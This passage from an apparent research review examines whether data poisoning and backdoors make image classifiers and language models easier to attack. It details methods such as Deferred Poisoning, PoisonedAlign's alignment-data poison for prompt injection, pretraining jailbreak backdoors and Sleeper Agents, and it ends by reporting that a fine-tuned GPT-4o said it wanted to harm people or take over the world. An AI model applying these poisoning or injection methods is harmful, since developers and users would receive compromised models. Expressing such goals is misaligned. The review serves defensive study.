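Optimising the trigger and the model together also makes backdoors more effective. For a traffic-sign trigger of fixed size and transparency, it raised the attack success rate by 39 percentage points over a method that optimised the two separately. But the gain again goes to the person who plants the backdoor, who controls both the trigger and the model.

### Making the loss curve sharply around every image

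He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, designed a poisoning attack that makes a model easier for anyone to attack later. It uses no trigger or target image. The poisoned classifier is meant to pass its owner's tests but be fragile in use.

Their method works on the loss, the number that measures how wrong a classifier's answer is. Training lowers the loss on the training images, but it doesn't determine whether the loss stays low for some distance around an image or rises steeply as soon as the image changes. When the classifier fits an image well, the loss there is near its minimum and has almost no slope, so its rise nearby depends on the curvature, or how quickly a slope appears as one moves away.

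If the loss is bowl-shaped around the image, a change h raises it by at most

slope × h + ½ × c × |h|²,

where c is the largest curvature in any direction. Take a slope of zero and a change of length 0.1. A curvature of 2 then allows the loss to rise by at most 0.01, while a curvature of 200 allows a rise of 1, which could easily be enough to change the answer. This is curvature with respect to the image. The bowl-shaped error surface that Halder and colleagues analysed is a function of the model's weights, and a model can sit in a gentle bowl of that kind while its loss curves sharply around each image.

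To make the curvature large, the poisoner needs to measure it with a single number. For an image with n pixel values, each pair of values has a curvature, which measures how much changing one value alters the effect of changing the other. These curvatures form an n-by-n table called the Hessian, H. The sum of its squared entries is tr(HᵀH). The largest curvature in any direction is at least the square root of tr(HᵀH)/n, so a poisoner who makes the sum large ensures sharp curvature in at least one direction.

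He et al. alternate between two steps. They first train a model on the clean images and slightly altered copies. Then they hold the model fixed and adjust the alterations to keep the loss low while increasing tr(HᵀH). The alterations change each pixel value by at most 3 levels out of 255, which is hard to see, and the labels stay correct. Afterwards, the poisoner gives the altered images to the victim, who trains their own model on them.

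Computing the full Hessian takes about 8 seconds for one small image, so the team instead computed the product of the Hessian and one vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds. This let them poison all of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, in about four hours. The poisoner needs access to the training set but not to the victim's model. The team computed its alterations with one network, VGG16, and the same alterations also weakened networks of other designs.

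The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, photographed digits (SVHN) and TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Robustness is the smallest change that fools the classifier, as a percentage of the image's size, averaged over the test images. Three attacks search for this change. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, PGD takes many steps, and DeepFool moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary. Each cell gives the figure for the clean classifier, then for the poisoned one.

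| Images | Network | Accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.82 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 1.86 → 0.58 | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
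| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 1.62 → 0.79 | 1.01 → 0.57 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 2.84 → 1.38 | 1.48 → 0.62 | 1.21 → 0.45 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 3.83 → 1.54 | 1.98 → 0.93 | 5.39 → 1.10 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 3.33 → 1.78 | 1.73 → 1.03 | 2.57 → 1.24 |
| SVHN | ResNet50 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 3.24 → 1.63 | 1.59 → 0.97 | 2.48 → 1.16 |

Robustness fell after poisoning in every case. On TinyImageNet with ResNet18, accuracy stayed at 0.72, but the size of the input change that the DeepFool attack needed to fool the model fell from 0.28 to 0.09. The drop was much smaller for the PGD attack, from 0.50 to 0.42.

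The poisoned CIFAR-10 and SVHN models were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. He and colleagues describe the accuracy of clean and poisoned models as almost the same, which is fair for TinyImageNet but not for these two datasets. A developer who expected 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and got 75% would probably investigate.

The lost accuracy could also distort the robustness figures, if images the classifier already gets wrong count as needing no change. But this effect is small. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it would lower the DeepFool figure only from 1.19 to about 1.00, whereas the measured figure was 0.32.

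The same team's success rates are easier to interpret. When PGD could change each pixel value by only one level out of 255, it cut the clean VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.89 to 0.71, and the poisoned one's from 0.75 to 0.21. The attack therefore succeeded on about 20% of the images that the clean model had classified correctly, and about 72% of those that the poisoned model had. The success rate was about 52 percentage points higher for the poisoned model, and the attacker doesn't need to know that anyone poisoned it.

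Even without an attacker, random noise can lower a poisoned model's accuracy more than a clean one's. Gaussian noise, the most common kind, lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy by 9 points and the poisoned one's by 30. The difference was smaller for some other combinations of model and noise. For example, noise that imitates dim light lowered the clean ResNet50's accuracy by 17 points and the poisoned one's by 23.

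### What limits the attack

In the experiments above, the poisoner altered every training image. He and colleagues also tried smaller shares with VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Share of images poisoned | Accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 2.53 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
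| 100% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

With 20% of the dataset poisoned, the poisoning barely worked. DeepFool needed a slightly smaller change than on the clean model, while PGD and FGSM needed larger ones. From 40% on, all three attacks became easier. A poisoner might well prefer 60% to 100%, because it nearly halves the change DeepFool needs and lowers accuracy by only 3 points. Either way, the poisoner needs to control a large part of the dataset, which is possible for someone who supplies a ready-made dataset but not for someone who can only slip in a few images. By contrast, Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor in a language model with 250 documents.

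A developer can also counter the attack during training. He and colleagues added a curvature penalty when training VGG16 on the poisoned data. This raised the DeepFool figure from 0.32 to 1.52, above the clean model's 1.19, and raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80. The effect on accuracy was worse for other networks. ResNet18 became more robust than its clean counterpart, but the defence lowered its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.71, compared with 0.81 for the clean model.

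Other defences were less effective than the curvature penalty. Standard adversarial training brought VGG16's DeepFool figure back to 0.94. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the loss with respect to the weights instead of the image, left it at 0.30. Common ways of varying the training images, such as blurring or compressing them, left it between 0.32 and 0.45. In the version published in 2026, He and colleagues added two more established defences for ResNet18. These gave figures of 0.92 and 0.85, compared with 1.54 for the curvature penalty.

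The penalty's success fits the explanation that curvature makes the poisoned model easier to fool, but doesn't prove it. The same penalty might also make a clean model more robust, and the team didn't train a clean model with it.

Other researchers have worked towards the same goal, although He and colleagues present the idea as new. Zhao and colleagues treat "robustness attacks" as a separate category and describe two more schemes that lower a network's resistance to adversarial examples while preserving its normal performance. It is therefore well established that poisoners can deliberately make image classifiers easier to fool, at least when they have a good deal of control over the data.

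### Ordinary backdoors in the same test

He and colleagues also measured the robustness of VGG16 models with ordinary backdoors, to show that their own attack was different. Whoever plants such a backdoor has no reason to care about adversarial examples, so any change in robustness would be a side effect. The comparison includes BadNet, WaNet and a label-consistent (clean-label) backdoor. It also includes the input-aware method, which makes a different trigger for each image, and SAPA, a poisoning method that takes the shape of the loss into account.

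| Model | Backdoor success | Accuracy | PGD | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.19 | 1.86 |
| BadNet | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.51 |
| Input-aware | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.57 |
| Label-consistent | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| WaNet | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 2.29 |
| SAPA | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Deferred Poisoning | – | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

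PGD and DeepFool both needed smaller input changes to fool each backdoored model than to fool the clean one, although the team concludes that backdoors "do not render the model more vulnerable". PGD needed a change of 0.78 on the BadNet model and 0.94 on the clean model. The change DeepFool needed was 15% smaller than on the clean model for SAPA and 46% smaller for WaNet.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of its own attack, Deferred Poisoning. The paper describes that attack as harmful once the poison share reaches 40% and seriously harmful at 60%. The DeepFool figures at those shares are 0.73 and 0.65, while the label-consistent backdoor scored 0.74 and WaNet 0.64. If the Deferred Poisoning figures show added vulnerability, so do the backdoor figures. The table does support a weaker claim, that ordinary backdoors do less damage than Deferred Poisoning at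 full strength.

The exception is FGSM, which needed a larger change to fool the WaNet model than the clean one (2.29 against 1.86). But an attacker would use PGD, which fooled the WaNet model with a change of 0.78, measured the same way. The high FGSM figure shows that a single-step attack works poorly on this model.

The backdoored models were 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the clean one, which could make them look less robust. A rough correction is to lower the clean model's figures in proportion to the lost accuracy. For BadNet, this gives 0.88 for PGD and 1.11 for DeepFool. BadNet's measured figures, 0.78 and 0.80, are still lower, and the same is true of the other four backdoored models.

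The bigger problem is that these results all come from one network and one dataset. The ten PGD and DeepFool comparisons also share a single clean model, so they aren't independent confirmations. If that model happened to be unusually robust, all ten would come out the same way. Some of the differences are also no larger than those at a 20% share of deferred poison, where some figures rose and others fell. The drop for WaNet is probably too large to be chance, but the drop for SAPA might be chance. The 2026 version reprints the same figures, so it doesn't provide a second test.

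Two other poisoning methods in the same work, EM and REM, poison images so that models trained on them perform badly. At the smallest dose, PGD succeeded on 22% and 23% of the images that VGG16 models poisoned with EM and REM had classified correctly, compared with 20% for the clean model. At the next dose, EM raised the success rate to 35% for VGG16, 53% for ResNet18 and 23% for ResNet50, compared with 19% to 20% for the clean models. Here too the poisoned models were easier to fool, but ResNet18's accuracy had also dropped from 0.81 to 0.66, which would have been a more obvious problem for its owner.

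### A detector that depends on the difference

In *Attack To Defend* (2024), Fares and Nandakumar built a detector for poisoned models on the assumption that these models are more sensitive to adversarial examples than clean ones. If that assumption were wrong, the detector shouldn't work.

The person checking a model needs about 2% of the clean training data and the ability to send the model images. They train a small reference model on these data and use PGD to make adversarial examples against it, allowing larger changes until the reference model fails on at least 99% of the images it used to get right. They then show the same altered images to the suspect model and compute

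sensitivity = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) / accuracy on clean images.

Dividing by the clean accuracy corrects for mistakes the model was already making. If the sensitivity exceeds a threshold, typically 0.6 to 0.7, the detector labels the model poisoned.

For each of three datasets, Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 clean models and 20 or 50 poisoned models per type of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 80% to 100% of the poisoned models, depending on the type of backdoor, and wrongly flagged at most 6.8% of the clean ones.

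The paper also reports the area under the curve, which is a more direct measure of this side effect. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model is more sensitive than a randomly chosen clean one, so it would be 50% if poisoning made no difference. Across seven types of backdoor, it ranged from 86.2% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.1% to 100% on traffic signs. The exact values are somewhat uncertain. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the published value is 96.9%, but the detector reportedly made no mistakes, which implies 100%.

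This is better evidence of a side effect than the table from He and colleagues, because it compares many poisoned models with many clean ones. The test also resembles an attack by an outsider, since whoever makes the adversarial examples has no access to the suspect model's weights, knows nothing about the trigger, and uses only similar images and a model of their own. These examples still fooled poisoned models more often than clean ones.

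The percentages show how reliably poisoned models are more sensitive, but not how much more sensitive they are. A small difference that appeared in every poisoned model would make a very good detector possible but would be of little use to an attacker. The attacks also poisoned a large share of the training images, from 5% to 50%. Most of the poisoned models were convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image in small patches, and the authors call for tests on newer vision transformers.

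An earlier detector, Cassandra, relied on the same assumption. In Fares and Nandakumar's comparison on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 91% of the models when the backdoor was a simple patch but only 57.5% when it was WaNet, where guessing would score 50%. They attribute this to Cassandra having to learn from examples of poisoned models, so it does badly on backdoors it hasn't seen.

They also tried to defeat their own detector by training a model that had a backdoor but resisted adversarial examples. The backdoor's success rate dropped substantially, which suggests that a poisoner can't easily remove the extra sensitivity and keep the backdoor. Pang and colleagues' prepared images still worked after retraining on adversarial examples, but they targeted single images, while a backdoor has to work on nearly all images.

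### How a backdoor could help other attacks

To explain why a backdoor would make a classifier more sensitive to changes unrelated to its trigger, Fares and Nandakumar suggested that adversarial examples use the route the backdoor has opened through the network. They tested this in models with patch backdoors by listing the 10,000 neurons whose activity changed most when they added the trigger to an image. They then made a second list for an adversarial change to the same image and measured the overlap. The overlap tended to be greater in poisoned models than in clean ones, though the size of the difference depended on the network and the type of backdoor.

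Earlier work on convolutional networks, cited in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), also fits this account. In that work, adversarial examples against backdoored models tended to end up in the class the poisoner had chosen. The coloured spots that Sun and colleagues used to make new triggers would lead one to expect the same result. This doesn't by itself mean that the models are easier to fool. If a model makes the same number of errors as before but more of them land in one class, the change helps only an attacker who wants that class.

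Karayalçin and colleagues studied how vision transformers represent a trigger. They recorded a network's internal activity on images with and without the trigger, then took the average difference as a single direction. Across 33 backdoored models, adding this difference to the activity for clean images made the models assign 93.7% of those images to the poisoner's chosen class. When the team removed the direction from the weights, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

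So these backdoors depend largely on one internal direction that contributes little to the network's normal classifications. Any change to an image that shifts the network's internal activity far enough in that direction should set off the backdoor, even if it doesn't look like the trigger. An attacker could find such a change by following the gradient of the loss, without knowing the backdoor exists. How much this helps the attacker depends on how much smaller the change is than the one needed to fool a clean model.

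Curvature offers another way to approach that question. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses backdoors in kernel regression, a simpler method that behaves like a very wide neural network and allows exact calculations. The poison is a cluster of nearly identical examples with the wrong label. If it moves the prediction for an input with the trigger by Δf, the loss at that input gains a curvature of

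R × (Δf)².

Doubling the backdoor's effect therefore quadruples the curvature, as long as R stays the same. This supports the idea that a strong ordinary backdoor produces some of the sharp curvature that Deferred Poisoning creates on purpose.

But R can be very small. For a common choice of kernel, it is r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between the input and the poisoned training examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If r is a tenth of ℓ, R is a hundredth of its value when r equals ℓ, so the backdoor hardly affects the curvature but still has about 99.5% of its full strength.

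Granziol argues that backdoors in deep networks are often of this kind. Late in training, a network tends to give all examples with the same label nearly the same internal representation, so an image with the trigger ends up very close to the poisoned examples. In his experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network, backdoors began to work at doses of poison too low for the trigger to be visible in the main direction of curvature. Penalising steep slopes during training could weaken the backdoors, but it always lowered accuracy somewhat, as the curvature penalty did for He and colleagues' ResNets.

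If that holds more widely, the heavily poisoned models in Fares and Nandakumar's tests are the most likely to show a side effect, and a backdoor planted with just enough poison to work might add much less vulnerability. But Granziol's theory describes the curvature at images that carry the trigger, and an attacker who didn't plant the backdoor would normally start from images that don't. Measuring the smallest change that fools a lightly poisoned model on clean images, and comparing it with the same measurement on several clean models, would test this directly.

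## Does poisoning make language models easier to jailbreak or hijack with injected instructions?

A poisoner can make a language model more vulnerable to prompt injection by anyone, and experiments on five models have measured the increase. The evidence on jailbreaks is more mixed. Very little is known about whether a backdoor planted for another purpose makes a model more vulnerable to either attack.

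Fine-tuning teaches a model the patterns its examples share as well as their contents. A model trained on polite answers about cooking will probably be polite about car repairs too. Poison can work the same way. If every poisoned example contains the same odd word, the model can learn to respond to that word, which creates a backdoor. If the examples share only a structure, such as two requests in a row with only the second answered, the model may learn a general tendency to follow the last instruction, which an attacker can exploit without a secret word.

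### Training a model to follow the last instruction

Prompt injection works when a model treats data as instructions. Suppose an online shop has a model summarise customer reviews, and one review contains an order to tell readers not to buy the product. The model then receives

shop's instruction + reviews + separator + attacker's instruction + attacker's data,

and the attack has worked if it gives the answer it would have given to the last two parts alone. The separator is a short text meant to make the model drop the first task. It can be a line break, a false statement that the task is complete, a request to ignore what came before, or a combination of these. The simplest attack uses no separator.

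*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PoisonedAlign, a method that poisons the data used for alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to be helpful and harmless. Each poisoned example joins two unrelated requests with a separator and gives the answer to the second as the correct one. In preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the answer to the first request is labelled as the worse one. Most research on prompt injection instead tries to improve the separator and leaves the model unchanged.

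The poisoner doesn't need to know what later attackers will ask for. Shao and colleagues built the poison from ordinary questions and answers, without using the tasks they later tested the models on. The poison worked about as well when the questions came from a different dataset than the one the victim used. They suggest that a poisoner could publish a poisoned dataset online, work as a paid annotator, or rate a chatbot's answers as an ordinary user.

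The team aligned one copy of each model on clean data and another on the same data plus 10% poison. They used 1,000 examples from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF and ORCA-DPO, so the poison came to 100 examples. They tested injection attacks on both copies using seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each task served as both the user's task and the attacker's injected one, which gave 49 pairings, with 100 attempts at each.

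The team scored the attacks in two ways. Under the loose score, an attack succeeds if the model completes the injected task correctly, whatever else it does. Under the strict score, the model must also not do the original task. The table gives the averages over the 49 pairings, first for the clean copy and then for the poisoned one. GPT-4o mini, the only one of the five models whose weights aren't public, could be trained only by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from single correct answers.

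| Model | Training | Strict, HH-RLHF | Strict, ORCA-DPO | Loose, HH-RLHF | Loose, ORCA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Preference | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | Preference | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.37 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-7B | Preference | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.38 → 0.56 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Falcon-7B | Preference | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
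| Llama-3-8B | Supervised | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | Supervised | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.69 |

The poisoned copy was easier to hijack in every comparison. Shao and colleagues highlight a rise of 0.33 for Llama-3-8B on ORCA-DPO, which is the largest of the twelve on the strict score. The average rise is 0.18 on the strict score and 0.11 on the loose one.

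### Following the attacker, or dropping the user

The two scores differ because a clean model often does both tasks. The clean Llama-3-8B completed the injected task at a rate of 0.56, but in about a third of those cases it also did the user's task, whereas the poisoned copy almost never did both. Of the 0.33 rise, only 0.15 comes from completing the injected task more often, and the other 0.18 from abandoning the user's task.

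In one pairing, for example, the user asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker asks whether a message is spam. On ORCA-DPO, poisoning raised the strict score from 0.00 to 0.72, but the loose score only from 0.60 to 0.72. The strict score overstates the effect of poisoning here because the clean model was already answering the attacker's question alongside the user's.

Which score matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a false review summary to replace the real one needs the model to drop its original task. If the goal is to make an agent send off a file while doing its work, poisoning helps only as much as it raises the loose score, and the attacker may prefer that the agent finish its original task so that the user notices nothing. With supervised fine-tuning, the two scores were nearly equal. GPT-4o mini had the largest rise in the loose score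 in the table, 0.19, so its poisoned copy did obey the attacker more often.

Both scores also depend on how well the model does the injected task. For summarisation, the score measures word overlap with a reference summary. Even a model that always follows the injected instruction gets only about 0.3, so poisoning could not raise the score much. When the injected task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the strict score for Llama-3-8B on ORCA-DPO rose from an average of 0.54 to 0.92.

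Comparing the poisoned copies with the clean copies is a much better test than comparing them with the original model. Clean alignment barely changed Llama-3-8B's average strict score, which was 0.39 before alignment and 0.39 or 0.37 after, but it raised the loose score from 0.51 to 0.55 or 0.56. On ORCA-DPO, the poisoned copy's loose score was 0.20 higher than the original model's. Comparing only those two would attribute the whole rise to the poison, although about a quarter of it came from clean alignment.

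The poisoned copies trained on 1,100 examples and the clean ones on 1,000, but the extra training is unlikely to explain the gap. When Shao and colleagues tried two kinds of poison that didn't imitate an injection, the scores changed by at most 0.02.

### How far the weakness extends

The poison was made with only one separator, the combination of all the others, because earlier work had found it the most effective. The poisoned Llama-3-8B was also easier to hijack with the other four attacks, including the one with no separator, on the task pairings tested. This is the best evidence that the model learned something more general than a trigger, because an effect that depended on the separator should have disappeared without it.

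A further comparison supports that reading. A conventional backdoor that used the same separator as its trigger, without a second request after it, raised the strict score by 0.11 and the loose score by 0.03. PoisonedAlign raised them by 0.27 and 0.11 on the same model and data. So teaching the model to react to the separator accounts for part of the effect, but the full effect requires examples that show the model obeying a second instruction.

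The attack's success grew with the share of poisoned examples and levelled off at about 10%, so the team chose that dose. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which suggests that 100 might also be enough in a much larger dataset. But PoisonedAlign teaches a different kind of behaviour, and Shao and colleagues tested it only with 1,000 clean examples. Commercial post-training uses far more data, and some of it may train models against this behaviour.

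The poison barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tests. The poisoned Llama-3-8B scored 63.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and 75.3% on school mathematics problems, while its clean copy scored 63.4% and 76.6%. Most of the other differences were also under two percentage points. The team acknowledges that a single poisoned example may look suspicious to a human reader, but expects few developers to read every example.

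Shao and colleagues tried two existing defences. One of them, BEAT, attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request and tests whether the model stops refusing. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught at least 98% of injections that used the combined separator against the preference-trained model, but only 12% to 16% of those with no separator. Against the model poisoned through supervised fine-tuning, it caught 18% to 25% of injections with the combined separator and none of those without a separator. BEAT also caught 68% to 81% of the combined-separator injections on the original, unpoisoned model, so it was reacting at least partly to the separator itself.

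The other defence, BAIT, examines the model rather than the prompt. It looks for a fixed answer that a backdoored model tends to produce, scores the model from 0 to 1, and counts anything above 0.90 as a backdoor. The clean and poisoned copies both scored 0.98 after preference training and 0.95 after supervised fine-tuning. BAIT therefore flagged all four and couldn't distinguish the poisoned copies from the clean ones, which makes sense because PoisonedAlign has no fixed answer to find. Shao and colleagues didn't test defences built specifically against prompt injection.

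Poisoning can also plant a backdoor that injected instructions activate with a secret trigger. As its title indicates, *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes injections that use such a backdoor to get past defences. This attack is narrower than PoisonedAlign, which helps every attacker, because it helps only the poisoner and anyone else who learns the trigger.

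All five models in Shao and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. The clean copies already completed the injected task in roughly half the attempts, so they had little resistance to lose. The researchers suspect that models which follow instructions well are easier to poison this way, because the poison redirects an ability they already have. Consistent with this, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, the better performers among the four open models, had the largest rises by the strict measure. If the pattern holds, newer models could be more vulnerable, but training against injection could also make the poison less effective, and four models are too few to show which effect would be stronger.

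The team repeated the test several times and got almost the same score each time, so random variation in the model's answers is better controlled. A second training run on the same poison might still give a somewhat different result.

### Jailbreak poison and safety training

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that models from several large developers can also learn susceptibility to jailbreaks in fine-tuning. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can use the model as soon as it ends, whereas poison introduced earlier has to survive any later training by the developer.

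Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested how well pre-training poison survives post-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then post-trained them for helpfulness and safety. Each poisoned model received one of four kinds of poison. Three were backdoors that, when triggered, made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model state a falsehood or favor some product.

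Three of the four attacks measurably survived post-training, but the jailbreak backdoor did not. The team sent the finished models harmful requests with the trigger attached and had a separate safety model judge the answers. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether the backdoor still worked and didn't try other jailbreaks. But their results are also some evidence against a general weakening. If the poison had made the models less likely to refuse, they should have answered more harmful requests with or without a working trigger, and there was no consistent increase.

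The trigger still often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text, which didn't happen with the clean models. A safety model that looks for harmful content may well classify such text as safe. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, since the models had only about a twentieth of the pretraining of their full versions. A more capable model might learn the backdoor properly from the same poison.

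The result appears to conflict with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that safety training on clean data may fail to remove a backdoor, but the two teams planted their backdoors at different stages. Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on a large amount of malicious data shortly before the safety training. Zhang and colleagues scattered a small share of poison at random through the pretraining text, and wrote it in chat formats that differed from the one the developer later used. Their attacker had much less control and left a weaker backdoor for safety training to overcome. Safety training may therefore fail to remove a strong backdoor, but an outsider may not manage to plant one.

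Whether a backdoor survives post-training probably also depends on the behaviour it triggers. Safety training largely trains models to refuse harmful requests, which a jailbreak backdoor has to overcome, while little in ordinary post-training counteracts gibberish after a strange string. The gibberish backdoor survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining text. Hu and colleagues' 2026 command backdoor also survived clean post-training, at the same 0.1% poisoning rate at which the jailbreak poison failed.

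In models with at least a billion parameters, the prompt-stealing backdoor's trigger extracted more of the confidential prompt than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models, and the gap grew when the attacker tried several times. In the smallest model, the trigger did slightly worse. Because both the attack and the model differ in this comparison, it doesn't show that poisoning made the models more vulnerable to further attacks. To show that, the team would have had to run the handwritten attack on the poisoned models as well.

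### Refusals that weaken without any poison

Fine-tuning on harmless data made LLaMA-2 and Mistral easier to attack, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests with no jailbreak. They scored the answers from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (fully useful). Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.22, all substantially higher than before fine-tuning. The training was quite aggressive, with a high learning rate, and a gentler run might do less harm.

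Harmless examples can have this effect because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's refusals. Training on an example adjusts the weights to make its answer more likely. A harmless example and a harmful one can adjust them in similar ways, for instance because both answers immediately comply with a detailed list of steps. *Safety Offset Learning* describes earlier work in which researchers searched harmless data for examples that resembled harmful ones in this respect and found that fine-tuning on them weakened safety.

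Training examples that look harmless can still weaken a model's refusals, which makes poison harder to define because someone could select them for that purpose. They also make it harder to choose a suitable control. If the clean half of the training data contains many such examples, the matched clean model loses refusals too, and the poison appears to have less effect than it would with safer data.

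The same 2026 work also argues that models produce harmful answers through a distinct mechanism that different types of harm share. When the researchers fine-tuned models after pruning weights from them, harmfulness scores were 88% lower for Llama and 59% and 32% lower for the two Qwen models. If many types of harm do share one mechanism, poison that makes it easier to activate for one type could do so for others.

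### Does poison for one behaviour weaken others?

The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) comes close to testing this. It used five methods to plant jailbreak backdoors in several open models and reported how often each model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The averages below are calculated from the five figures for each model.

| Model | Original | Five backdoored versions | Average of the five |
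|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.05% | 27.27% to 38.40% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10.53% | 9.09% to 12.12% | 10.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 34.12% | 31.82% to 38.12% | 36.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.47% | 51.06% to 61.70% | 57.6% |

Without the trigger, the smallest LLaMA-2 complied with harmful requests more often after poisoning, two models barely changed, and Mistral complied much less. The benchmark paper attributes the high compliance rates without a trigger to weak safety training in the original models. That explains why the original Mistral complied so often, but not why its backdoored versions refused more. They probably did so because their training data also included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the original Mistral rarely refused.

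The increase for LLaMA-2-7B could come from the poison or from the fine-tuning itself, because the baseline is the model before any fine-tuning. The original and backdoored models may also have been tested on different prompts, since the original LLaMA-2 rates fit a test set of 19 prompts or a multiple of 19 (21.05% is 4 out of 19), while most of the backdoored rates fit a set of 99. If the original model was tested on only 19 prompts, four successes are too few to support any conclusion about a 13-point rise.

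*BackdoorLLM* also covers backdoors that change a model's tone or make it refuse harmless requests, but its main comparison tests each of these backdoors only for the behaviour it is meant to cause. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model with a tone backdoor becomes easier to jailbreak.

Shao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of this spill-over, with the matched clean model that *BackdoorLLM* lacks, though they meant it only to show that their own method was superior. They adapted two earlier kinds of poison and tested the resulting models against prompt injection. One reverses the preferences in some of the training pairs. The other, based on the universal jailbreak backdoor, makes the model prefer the answer to an unrelated question when a secret word appears. Compared with a clean copy of Llama-3-8B, the reversed preferences changed the strict score by 0.01 and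 the loose score by −0.01, and the secret word changed them by −0.01 and −0.02. So neither poison made injection noticeably easier as a side effect, although the test covered only one old model and one kind of attack.

Other evidence also suggests that simple backdoors stay narrow. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes 75 small models trained to repeat a hostile sentence when a trigger was present. When each model was given 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 never produced the sentence, and none produced it more than five times. The failures tended to involve the same prompts in different models, mostly requests to transform a given text. However, these prompts couldn't reveal whether the models had become easier to jailbreak.

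Backdoor designers often have a reason to preserve a model's refusals. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor and paired each harmful answer after the trigger with a refusal of a harmful request without it. From these refusals, the model learns to comply only when the trigger is present, which keeps the backdoor hidden. The refusals may also repair any general damage from the harmful answers. A poisoner who left them out might produce a model that is easier for anyone to jailbreak and easier for its developer to catch.

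### When one bad lesson spreads

The strongest evidence that training on one behaviour can affect others comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements.

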